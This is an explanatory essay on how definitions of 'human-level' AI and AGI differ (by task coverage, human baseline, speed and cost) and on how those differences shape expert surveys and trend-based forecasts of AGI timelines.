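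## Human-level at what, and compared with which people?

GPT-5 could match an engineer on two-hour programming tasks, but engineers also do other work, and some engineers are much better than others. Calling an AI human-level in general requires deciding how to combine many skills into one verdict and which people set the standard. Either decision can change the verdict, even if the hardware, the time and the price stay the same.

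### Why matching people at everything means surpassing them at most things

AI skills improve at different rates. Computers overtook people at arithmetic long before a machine beat the world chess champion in 1997, and Go took almost two decades more. Grace points out that when an AI acquires the last human skill, it will already be far past human level at many others. She thinks the term "human-level" is misleading because it suggests a machine that competes with people as an equal.

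Let sᵢ be an AI's level at skill i, on a scale where a person scores 1. If "human-level" means at least as good as a person at everything, the AI qualifies when

min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) ≥ 1,

so its weakest skill decides the matter. Suppose there are ten skills, and AI overtakes people at each one at a random moment in a 20-year period. On average, it overtakes them at the last skill after about 18 years. By then it has been ahead at the other nine for an average of about nine years each. Real skills don't improve independently, so the gaps could be smaller, but they would disappear only if AI acquired every skill at once.

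Slow hardware is also more likely to rule out a system under this strict reading. The slow emulation can eventually do any desk job, but it can't brake in time for a pedestrian, and that one failure is enough to disqualify it.

The alternative is to call an AI human-level if it is competitive with a person overall, being better at some things and worse at others. One way to express this is a weighted average,

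w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ ≥ 1,

where the weights add up to 1. But someone has to choose the weights, and one enormous score can outweigh failure at everything else. A calculator that does arithmetic a million times as fast as a person would pass, even if arithmetic had a weight of only one thousandth.

AI Impacts considers this reading hard to define in a meaningful way. A machine such as a microscope may be worth as much as an employee without having agency or superior cognitive abilities, or putting people out of work, which are the traits that make human-level AI interesting. AI Impacts therefore prefers the strict reading, but warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine meets it. For example, an AI that could do all AI research but couldn't follow a film would fail the strict test, yet it could transform the field.

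### Rating one skill at a time

Rating each skill separately avoids the problem of combining them. One scale from the literature on AI alignment compares a system with the people who program or operate it:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | It can do nothing that its operators can't | Chess programs in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | It is weaker overall but makes some surprising moves | Chess programs in 1986 |
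| Par-human | It wins some contests and loses others | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | It performs as well as exceptionally able people | Chess programs just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | It always wins | Chess programs in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its results | Chess programs in about 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | It is far better than people, who may not understand how it wins | Go programs from about 2017 |
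| Optimal | Nothing could do better | Checkers programs in 2007 |

The order can vary. People can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so optimal play in that game isn't superhuman. A program that beats every master is superhuman, but it isn't yet efficient if it occasionally makes a move that a master can see is wrong.

Each level has different implications for safety. An infrahuman system may surprise its operators with a single tactic, but not with its overall performance. Operators can no longer count on winning against a par-human system. An efficient system will notice any opportunity that a person would notice.

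The par-human example specifies a home computer because the same program can be par-human against a strong amateur on one machine and superhuman on another, as Hippke's tests of Stockfish 8 showed.

The same literature recommends avoiding "human-level". The phrase suggests a human balance of abilities, such as being about as good as a person at both conversation and arithmetic, which no AI is likely to have. Critics often derail the discussion by objecting to this. Using the phrase as a synonym for AGI is also confusing, because a narrow program can be human-level at chess and a general intelligence could in principle be less capable than a person.

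The forum post *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* adds that the phrase distracts people from what makes an AI dangerous. They may dismiss a system because it can't invent salsa recipes, or because it still loses to the best players of the board game Diplomacy, but neither weakness makes it safe. The phrase may also lead them to think the danger begins with consciousness.

### Which people set the standard?

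Even for a single skill, whether a system is human-level depends on which people it is compared with. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, compare definitions from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. They note that each definition could refer to the best person at a task, a person chosen at random or an average of all humanity. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes the differences between people as a core problem with the idea of human-level intelligence.

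Chess shows how much this matters. The table gives Stockfish 8's expected average score against each of three human players, calculated from Hippke's ratings with the Elo formula.

| Positions examined per move | Against a beginner (800) | Against a strong amateur (1900) | Against the highest-rated human ever (2882) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 99.8% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 68,000 | over 99.9% | 99.4% | 39% |
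| 17.5 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 92% |

With the least compute, Stockfish 8 is human-level by the standard of a strong amateur, but not by that of a champion. The median adult would be an even lower standard, because most adults seldom play chess.

A team sets a higher standard than its individual members. Suppose each person has a 30 per cent chance of knowing the answer to any question on a test, independently of everyone else. A team of three would answer 66 per cent of the questions correctly and a team of ten would answer 97 per cent, provided they could recognise a right answer when one of them suggested it. An AI that scored 60 per cent would have twice the score of a typical person but a slightly lower score than a team of three.

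A published human baseline may not represent the people it seems to. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) say in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that AI researchers often test whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. Samples are often small, people and models sometimes answer different questions, and many studies don't report how uncertain their results are. On GPQA Diamond, experts in the relevant subjects average about 70 per cent, and Romero and colleagues put the leading models at 85 to 88 per cent. The models beat the average expert, but these scores don't show whether they would beat the best expert or a team.

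A baseline must also specify which tools people may use. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give the example of a self-driving car. The useful comparison may be with a person driving a modern car with safety aids, because the self-driving car would replace that driver and car.

### How wide is the human range?

The choice of comparison group matters less if people differ very little in intelligence, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, has argued. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* explains his view that the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the immense gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. On this view, an AI might take ten years to get from mouse level to chimpanzee level and ten more to reach an average person's level, then overtake Einstein the next day.

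The history of Go seemed to support him. In 1997, the best program beat an 11-year-old, but only with an 11-stone head start. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional without a head start. Six months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one.

Other games took longer. Chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating Kasparov, according to Grace's *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (2015). AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives a similar figure for checkers. A program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, and in 1994 another beat the second-highest-rated player in history. AI seems to have taken only two or three years to surpass the human champions at the quiz show Jeopardy, but it started from the lower end of champion level.

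The time AI takes to cross the human range is an imperfect measure of how wide that range is, because the time also depends on how fast designs and hardware improve. Another measure is the extra compute needed, and by Hippke's figures Stockfish 8 needs about 21 times as much to match Kasparov as to match a strong amateur. If computers doubled in speed every two years, faster hardware alone would take a program as well designed as Stockfish 8 from the amateur's level to Kasparov's in about nine years. The first chess programs had much worse designs, so they needed more improvement.

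Grace (2015) argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* that human intelligence could span a wide range even though human brains are nearly identical. In a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some might reach hundreds of miles an hour while others barely crawl. A slow one may just have a broken fuel tank, which someone could fix in an afternoon, but someone who has just built a first car that goes equally slowly still has nearly all the design work ahead. Differences in human intelligence may similarly come from harmful mutations, which keep appearing while natural selection removes them. If so, the human range reflects how much damage a brain can carry and doesn't measure how hard it is to design a better one.

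Slate Star Codex found Grace's data convincing but her explanation incomplete, because it doesn't show why the gap between a mouse and an average person isn't far larger than the gap between an average person and a genius. One possible explanation is that people differ far more than Yudkowsky assumed. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread of 450, while the smallest of these brains was at least 550 cubic centimetres larger than a chimpanzee's. Slate Star Codex acknowledges that brain volume is only weak evidence of intelligence.

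Another possible explanation is that a system's skills are uneven. Slate Star Codex suggests that self-driving cars had faster reflexes than people and judged distances better, but coped worse with ice or animals on the road. Such a system could spend years in the human range because its strengths and weaknesses average out, even though few of its individual skills are close to a person's.

The records from chess and checkers support Grace's view, at least for single skills. They are weaker evidence about general ability, which depends on many skills at once and has no agreed measure.

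### How definitions of AGI answer these questions

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate AI systems by performance and generality. Their performance levels are Emerging (about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better), Competent (at least the 50th percentile), Expert (the 90th), Exceptional (the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). The percentiles cover only adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with adults who are literate and fluent in English.

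A Competent AGI has to reach the median on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some. Morris and colleagues don't specify how many tasks "most" means. They expect it to be a very high percentage but probably not 100, so a system could lack one skill and still qualify. In September 2023, they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging.

These levels depend on what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, and they include no general speed requirement. Slow hardware would therefore make a system fail only at tasks with deadlines. Chess played with a clock is one such task. Morris and colleagues list Stockfish as Superhuman without specifying a computer, although it would drop several levels on a slow enough machine.

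*A Definition of AGI* uses a different standard, a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, based on a long-established theory of human cognition, and gives each a maximum of 10 per cent. A total of 100 per cent signifies AGI. These are the scores for two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
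| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the table describes progress up to 2025. The 10 per cent maximum stops one outstanding skill from making up for many missing ones, the way the calculator's arithmetic did. But a high total can still hide a serious weakness, since a system could score 90 per cent without being able to store any new long-term memories. *A Definition of AGI* therefore recommends publishing the whole profile.

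This definition counts speed as a separate ability, so slow hardware could make a system fail. The speed tests include copying as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds and responding to a signal. The slow emulation would probably score zero on them, which would limit its total to 90 per cent. It would also lose marks for conversation, where long delays count against a system. By this definition, it would therefore not be an AGI, even if the person it copied scored 100 per cent.

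In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a newer framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten abilities, including attention, learning and social cognition, and treat speed separately. They propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, giving both the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile would show what percentage of the sample the system outperforms at each ability.

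Few people are above the median at all ten abilities. If the abilities were independent, only about one person in 1,000 would be. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, a standard bell-curve model predicts that only about one person in 11 would be above the median at all ten. A system that only just beat the median at all ten would therefore be a better all-rounder than most people.

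Burnell and colleagues say that speed depends partly on how a system thinks and partly on its hardware and network, so it doesn't fit well as a cognitive ability. They would still measure it, because a self-driving car has to spot hazards in time and a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Slow hardware would therefore worsen a system's speed results but not its ten ability scores, unless the ability tests had time limits.

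Romero and colleagues want to compare AI with everyone in the world. They rate the difficulty of a question as

L = −log_B(p),

where p is the share of the world's population who would answer it correctly and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, one person in ten could answer a level 1 question and one in a hundred could answer a level 2 question. Suppose 70 per cent of experts can answer a question, but only one person in 1,000 is an expert and nobody else can answer it. Its level is about 0.2 among experts and 3.2 for the world as a whole.

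No one has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues ask a language model to estimate p. They give it the results from groups that have taken a test and ask it to adjust for differences in age, schooling, health and language. As a check, they had it predict a whole sample's results from a subgroup's, and they report small errors for their best method. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the estimates are right for people who haven't been tested. Their scales assume exam conditions, so slow hardware would matter only if the exam had a time limit.

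OpenAI's definition, which requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, doesn't specify which humans. If it means the people who do each job now, the standard is much higher than a typical adult's performance, and Morris and colleagues place it at about their Exceptional level. They object that the definition may miss abilities without a clear economic value, such as emotional intelligence. They also note that a system might be able to do valuable work but not be used for it, for legal or social reasons.

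Slow hardware could easily make a system fail OpenAI's test, since an engineer who takes a year to do a day's work doesn't outperform human engineers. The same is true of a test that Fletcher and Khan attribute to Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI passes Mann's test for a job if an employer tries it out and hires it without knowing that it is an AI, and few employers would hire the slow emulation.

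### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's time horizon avoids choosing a percentile by ranking tasks according to how long skilled people need to do them. AI systems succeed less often as tasks get longer, and Romero and colleagues note that a logistic curve fits this decline well. If t is the time a person needs and h is the AI's time horizon, the chance of success is

1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b determines how steeply it falls. When t equals h, the AI succeeds half the time. With a two-hour horizon and b equal to 1, it would complete 67 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

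A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the AI works, because both t and h measure human time. Suppose an agent takes 30 minutes to do a task that takes a person two hours. On a computer 1,000 times slower, it would need 500 hours, or about three weeks. Its horizon would still be two hours if the tester was willing to wait. But if the tester stopped every attempt after two hours, the agent could finish only tasks that take a person less than about half a minute. The horizon therefore measures how difficult a task an AI can handle, and slow hardware lowers it only if the test has a time limit.

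Romero and colleagues think measuring tasks in human hours makes comparisons more meaningful. But they caution that the people in the sample are a very specific group and that no single measure of task length works for every kind of thinking.

### Is "human-level" a property of a system at all?

*The Relativity of AGI* argues that a system has no level of its own, even if everyone agrees on a human baseline. It expresses a claim of general intelligence as

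AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B),

where A is the system, T is a set of tasks, μ is how often each task comes up, Π is the method of scoring and B is a budget of compute, memory, practice, time and tools. If a claim leaves out any of these, it is undefined, not false. Slow hardware can make a system fail because B includes a limit on time.

A tiny change in the mix of tasks can also change whether a system qualifies. Suppose a system must succeed at 90 per cent of tasks to qualify, and it succeeds at 90.1 per cent. If the share of tasks it can't do rises by 0.2 percentage points, it no longer qualifies, although the system hasn't changed. *The Relativity of AGI* adds that people are not general in any formal sense either, because they are good at the tasks their environment and culture have prepared them for.

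Even so, a measure based on an arbitrary standard can be useful. Romero and colleagues point out that the metre and horsepower also began as agreed comparisons with something familiar. Morris and colleagues would deal with changing tasks by continuing to add new ones to the test, and once a system passed nearly all of them, its remaining failures would be too unusual to matter much.

A commenter on the *Taboo* post defended "human-level" as a rough term for hypothetical systems that are neither obviously better nor obviously worse than people across a broad range of abilities. The commenter suggested a range from the 10th to the 100th percentile at the tasks under discussion. The post's author replied that nothing special happens to the risk when an AI becomes smarter than half of humanity, so an IQ of 95, 107 or 126 would be just as meaningful a threshold. The term may be good enough for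 general conversation, but a safety rule would need a more specific one.

### Do current models already qualify?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that it does. They start from a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They conclude that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are now generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

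Johnson, writing for the University of California, compares AI with individual people. No individual knows everything or can do every cognitive task, so Johnson doesn't require that of a machine. Johnson also doesn't require a machine to have a body, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

Chen and colleagues consider three levels of evidence. At the lowest, a system can hold an adequate conversation. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, people judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time. The next level requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues say that leading models meet the two lower standards and that this is enough for general intelligence.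 They regard speed and efficiency as possible results of general intelligence, not part of its definition, so slow hardware could not disqualify a system.

Other definitions give a different answer. In 2025, *A Definition of AGI* scored GPT-5 at a little over halfway to AGI, with no ability to store long-term memories. Chen and colleagues ask for strong performance across many fields but not universal mastery, while *A Definition of AGI* requires full marks for every ability. They could therefore disagree about whether a model is an AGI even if they agreed about everything it can do.

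Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objects to judging AI by its behaviour. He argues that we already know how language models work, since their developers built them to predict the next token, and that this explains what they do without invoking intelligence. In his view, to establish AGI, someone would have to show behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. But people would fail this test too if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely. Knowing that a model learned to predict tokens also doesn't explain how it solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, says that nobody has a detailed account of how language models' abilities emerged.

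A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) raised an older objection. A large enough look-up table, which stores a suitable response for every situation, could in principle handle any task, so it would count as intelligent under the informal definition. But no physical machine could hold this table. With 30 characters to choose from, there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible conversations of 1,000 characters, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The table therefore counts as human-level unless the definition limits memory to what a real computer could have.

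## How do forecasts change with the definition?

If Chen and colleagues are right, human-level AI had arrived by February 2026. Researchers who answered AI Impacts' latest survey gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, or by 2098 when the question was worded differently. Many forecasters are dating different events, so gaps this wide don't necessarily mean they disagree about how fast AI is improving.

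### Every task or every occupation

The best controlled evidence on how wording affects forecasts comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI venues four times since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues report the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked 1,714 people about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked another 774 about full automation of labour, which exists when all occupations are fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption.

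Each respondent gave three pairs of answers, each made up of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers, averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50 per cent. The table gives that year for all four surveys. The 2016 date for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a wait of 122 years. The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

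| Survey | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts collected the last set of answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and discarded some because they came from people it had invited by mistake. The survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the venues AI Impacts draws its sample from.

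The gap between the two columns is odd, because the questions are nearly equivalent. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation can't become feasible later than HLMI. *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a forum discussion of the surveys, says that Katja Grace meant "task" to be general enough to include a whole occupation. AI Impacts also randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, so the two groups should have had similar opinions on average. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that the 2023 dates, taken literally, imply that machines would do everything better and more cheaply than people, including AI research, generations before they could do every job.

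Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap exists, but they suggest several reasons. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. For this to explain the gap, respondents would have to be very pessimistic about disruption. Suppose they gave full automation an 80 per cent chance by 2116 if science continues undisturbed, and no chance otherwise. They would then need to put the chance of a disruption at 37.5 per cent to bring the overall chance down to 50 per cent.

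Respondents' examples count against another possible explanation, that people imagined physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". When Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Respondents may also have pictured employers actually replacing their staff, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

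The order of the questions may matter too. Before giving a date for all occupations, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automating every occupation seem harder. If so, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the way the question was asked changed the answers even though the event was the same.

Even when the definition is clear, survey dates for HLMI depend partly on how the question is asked and how the answers are analysed. In 2023, half the respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. The first group's answers put HLMI 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away, although both had read the same definition. Grace and colleagues gave the two formats equal weight to arrive at 2047. Adamczewski (2024),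 in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that fitting curves to the answers and combining those curves both require judgement calls.

### Most professions or nearly all tasks

An older, looser definition produced an earlier date. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Their "high-level machine intelligence" only had to match a typical person at most professions, regardless of cost. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, the median expert gave such a system a 10 per cent chance of existing by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075.

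Müller and Bostrom's 50 per cent date is 21 years earlier than the one AI Impacts obtained in 2016 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply. Either the wording or the choice of experts could account for the whole difference. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents were leading AI researchers, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. People who work on AGI tend to expect it sooner. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* compared published predictions and estimated that this kind of selection could shift a median by a few decades at most, enough to cover the 21 years.

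A comparison in which the same people answer both questions avoids this problem. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. They asked what share of the tasks that people are paid to do machines could feasibly automate, and when the share would reach 90 and 99 per cent. The median answers were:

| Share of paid tasks | Year |
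|---|---|
| 21.5% | 2018 |
| 40% | 2023 |
| 60% | 2028 |
| 90% | 2043 |
| 99% | 2068 |

If "human-level" means able to do most paid tasks, these respondents expected it between 2023 and 2028. If it means able to do 99 per cent of them, they expected it in 2068. They expected going from 90 to 99 per cent to take 25 years. These dates differ because the definition changes, while the respondents' view of how fast AI is improving stays the same. Müller and Bostrom's definition, "most professions", is at the low end of this range, and AI Impacts' "every task" is at the high end.

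Müller and Bostrom also asked their experts how soon machines would greatly surpass every person in most professions. The experts gave a 10 per cent chance that this would happen within two years of high-level machine intelligence and a 75 per cent chance within 30 years. Two forecasters who agree on when both events will happen could therefore give dates decades apart for "human-level" AI, if one uses the term for the earlier event and the other for the later one.

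### Forecasts from 2026

Recent forecasts differ in the same way. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median forecast in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The first requires a single system to pass a short list of tests that includes typed conversation, school mathematics and a video game. The second requires a system that can hold a two-hour conversation with expert interrogators and assemble a model car. Neither question has a price limit.

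*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a much more demanding definition. It reports an April and May survey of the institute's regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). To count as AGI, a system had to be commercially available and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

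These two dates assume that AGI will exist before 2100, so they look too early beside the others. The institute first asked for the chance of that happening, and the median answer was 80 per cent. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50 = 40 per cent. An overall chance of 50 per cent requires a conditional chance of 62.5 per cent, halfway between the experts' figures of 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. That puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s, although combining medians from separate questions gives only a rough answer.

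The panelists were also forecasting their own opinion, because the question was whether more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, and they might be slow to agree. *Introducing LEAP* records a correction to an earlier report on the same panel, which had presented a forecast of what panelists would say as if it were a plain probability.

At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when a single company, the leading AI developer, will have an automated coder. This is an AI so good that the company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported a median of mid-2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Eli Lifland. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly earlier dates. A third member, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60 per cent chance of an automated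 coder by January 2030.

The group brought its forecasts forward sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028.

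| Forecast | Tasks | People compared | Cost limit | Speed limit | Must it be in use or on sale? | Latest median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions | A typical person | None | None | No | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI, 2024 | Every task | Human workers | Below workers' cost | None stated | No | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, full automation, 2024 | Every occupation | Human workers | Below workers' cost | None stated | No | 2098 |
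| Metaculus, weakly general AI, July 2026 | A short list of tests | Varies by test | None | Only within the tests | No | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI, July 2026 | Conversation, exams, programming, assembly | Varies by test | None | Only within the tests | No, but someone must announce it | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI, spring 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks in every desk occupation | 90th-percentile professionals | Five times human labour | None stated | On sale | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
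| AI Futures Project, automated coder, April 2026 | Coding at the leading AI company | Its software engineers | Whatever the company would accept | Whatever the company would accept | No public release | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher, November 2026 | AI research | The world's best researchers | Whatever the company would accept | Whatever the company would accept | No public release | 2027 |

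The price limits explain little of the spread in forecasts. A fivefold gap in price closes in under eight months if prices fall 13-fold a year, and in about four years if they fall only as fast as the price of chips. The definitions differ much more in which tasks they include and which people they compare AI with. For example, an AI could write all of a company's software and still be worse than a good lawyer at most legal work.

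Almost none of the definitions limit how long the AI may take. The engineer program may cost less than an engineer, even though it takes a year to do a day's work. If its drawings were also slightly better than the engineer's, it would do that task "better and more cheaply", unless "better" includes faster. The survey respondents probably assumed that it does, but the definition leaves this open to interpretation.

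### What trends in hardware and software can date

Some forecasters extrapolate a trend instead of asking experts, and their choice of trend determines which event they predict. A hardware trend gives the year when a certain amount of compute will fall to a certain price. Forecasts like Moravec's used this method, and the hardware arrived on time without human-level AI. The forecast year also depends on the estimate of the brain's compute. If chips keep improving 1.49-fold a year, they will take 23 years to go from the bottom of Carlsmith's range of estimates to the top.

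A software trend gives the year when AI will reach a certain level on some measure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. If U is the uplift and the quantity U − 1 doubles at a steady rate, then

months = doubling time × log₂((U needed − 1) ÷ (U now − 1)).

In August, Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. He considered 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible value for present uplift, and with that value the same formula gives spring 2030. Both dates are for a 20-fold speedup in coding, which is only part of what people do.

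Other ways of measuring software progress give very different results. The economist Robin Hanson asked researchers how far their own part of AI had come in 20 years, as a share of the distance still to go. Many answered about 5 per cent. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* calculates that these answers imply a wait of about 200 years, while researchers who named a date directly usually expected human-level AI within decades. It concludes that software progress is less smooth than hardware progress and hard to measure well.

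Human-level performance needs hardware and software together. Let C be the compute that a given budget buys and R the compute that the best available design needs to match people. Performance reaches human level when

C ≥ R.

A hardware trend measures changes in C, and a software trend measures changes in R. Suppose R is 1,000 times C. If only chips improve, closing the gap takes 17 years. If better algorithms also cut R to a third each year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimate for matching scores that models have already reached, it takes 4.6 years. A forecast needs both C and R. If nobody has a design that could match people on any machine, R is undefined, and even a design that could match people may need more compute than anyone can afford.

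The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey also thought that all the inputs they were asked about had been important to AI progress. They estimated that progress over the previous decade would have suffered most if the cost of computing had fallen only half as much, and least if there had been half as much algorithmic progress or researcher effort. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, suspect that some people misunderstood the question, because more than expected answered that halving an input would have made no difference or stopped progress entirely.

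The AI Futures Project combines the two in a measure called effective compute, which counts a more efficient training method as if it were extra hardware. This avoids choosing between C and R, but the forecaster still has to decide how much effective compute the event requires, so the date still depends on how the event is defined. The group first used METR's time horizons to estimate that amount, then found that it couldn't say what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It now gives more weight to coding uplift and also considers AI companies' revenue.

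### How much of the disagreement is about pace?

The table below uses the surveys to compare the effect of changing the question with the effect of changing the people or the year. In each row, one thing differs and the rest stays roughly the same.

| What differed | What stayed the same | Difference in date |
|---|---|---|
| Every task or every occupation | Random groups from one survey, 2023 | 69 years |
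| 90% or 99% of paid tasks | The same respondents, 2018 | 25 years |
| Eight-hour software tasks or AGI | One panel of experts, 2026 | 20 years |
| Giving years or giving probabilities | The definition of HLMI, 2023 | 17 years |
| Asking in 2022 or in 2023 | The definition of HLMI | 13 years |
| First degree in Asia or elsewhere | The definition of HLMI, 2023 | 11 years |
| Experts or the general public | Eight-hour software tasks, 2026 | 7 years |

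The software row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked its panel when an AI would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups were dating the same event, so they disagree about how fast AI will progress. But the experts' dates for this event and for AGI are 20 years apart, more than twice the nine-year gap between superforecasters and the public.

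Averages hide much of the disagreement between individuals, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks. It notes that someone could expect rapid benchmark gains and still think HLMI is far off. The result suggests that people who give early dates expect faster progress and aren't just using an easier definition.

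Researchers also disagree about whether current methods are enough to reach AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian article, reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, a small sample. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, with no limit on cost. 22 per cent said AGI already exists, and another 44 per cent expected it within five years. But 52 per cent thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 19 per cent thought current methods were sufficient. Some of the 52 per cent must also have believed AGI already exists or expected it within five years, so they may have had different systems in mind.

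The argument in November 2026 was mostly about the pace of progress. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Under the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model less than three months earlier, a speedup of the size this implied had less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, with no change in the definition.

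*Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz's response to the same report, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He and Lifland are forecasting the same event and disagree only a little. Mowshowitz also lists other meanings of "timelines", including when AI takes over AI research, when it visibly affects the physical world and when human decisions stop changing the outcome. Two people who mean different events could easily give dates years apart without disagreeing.

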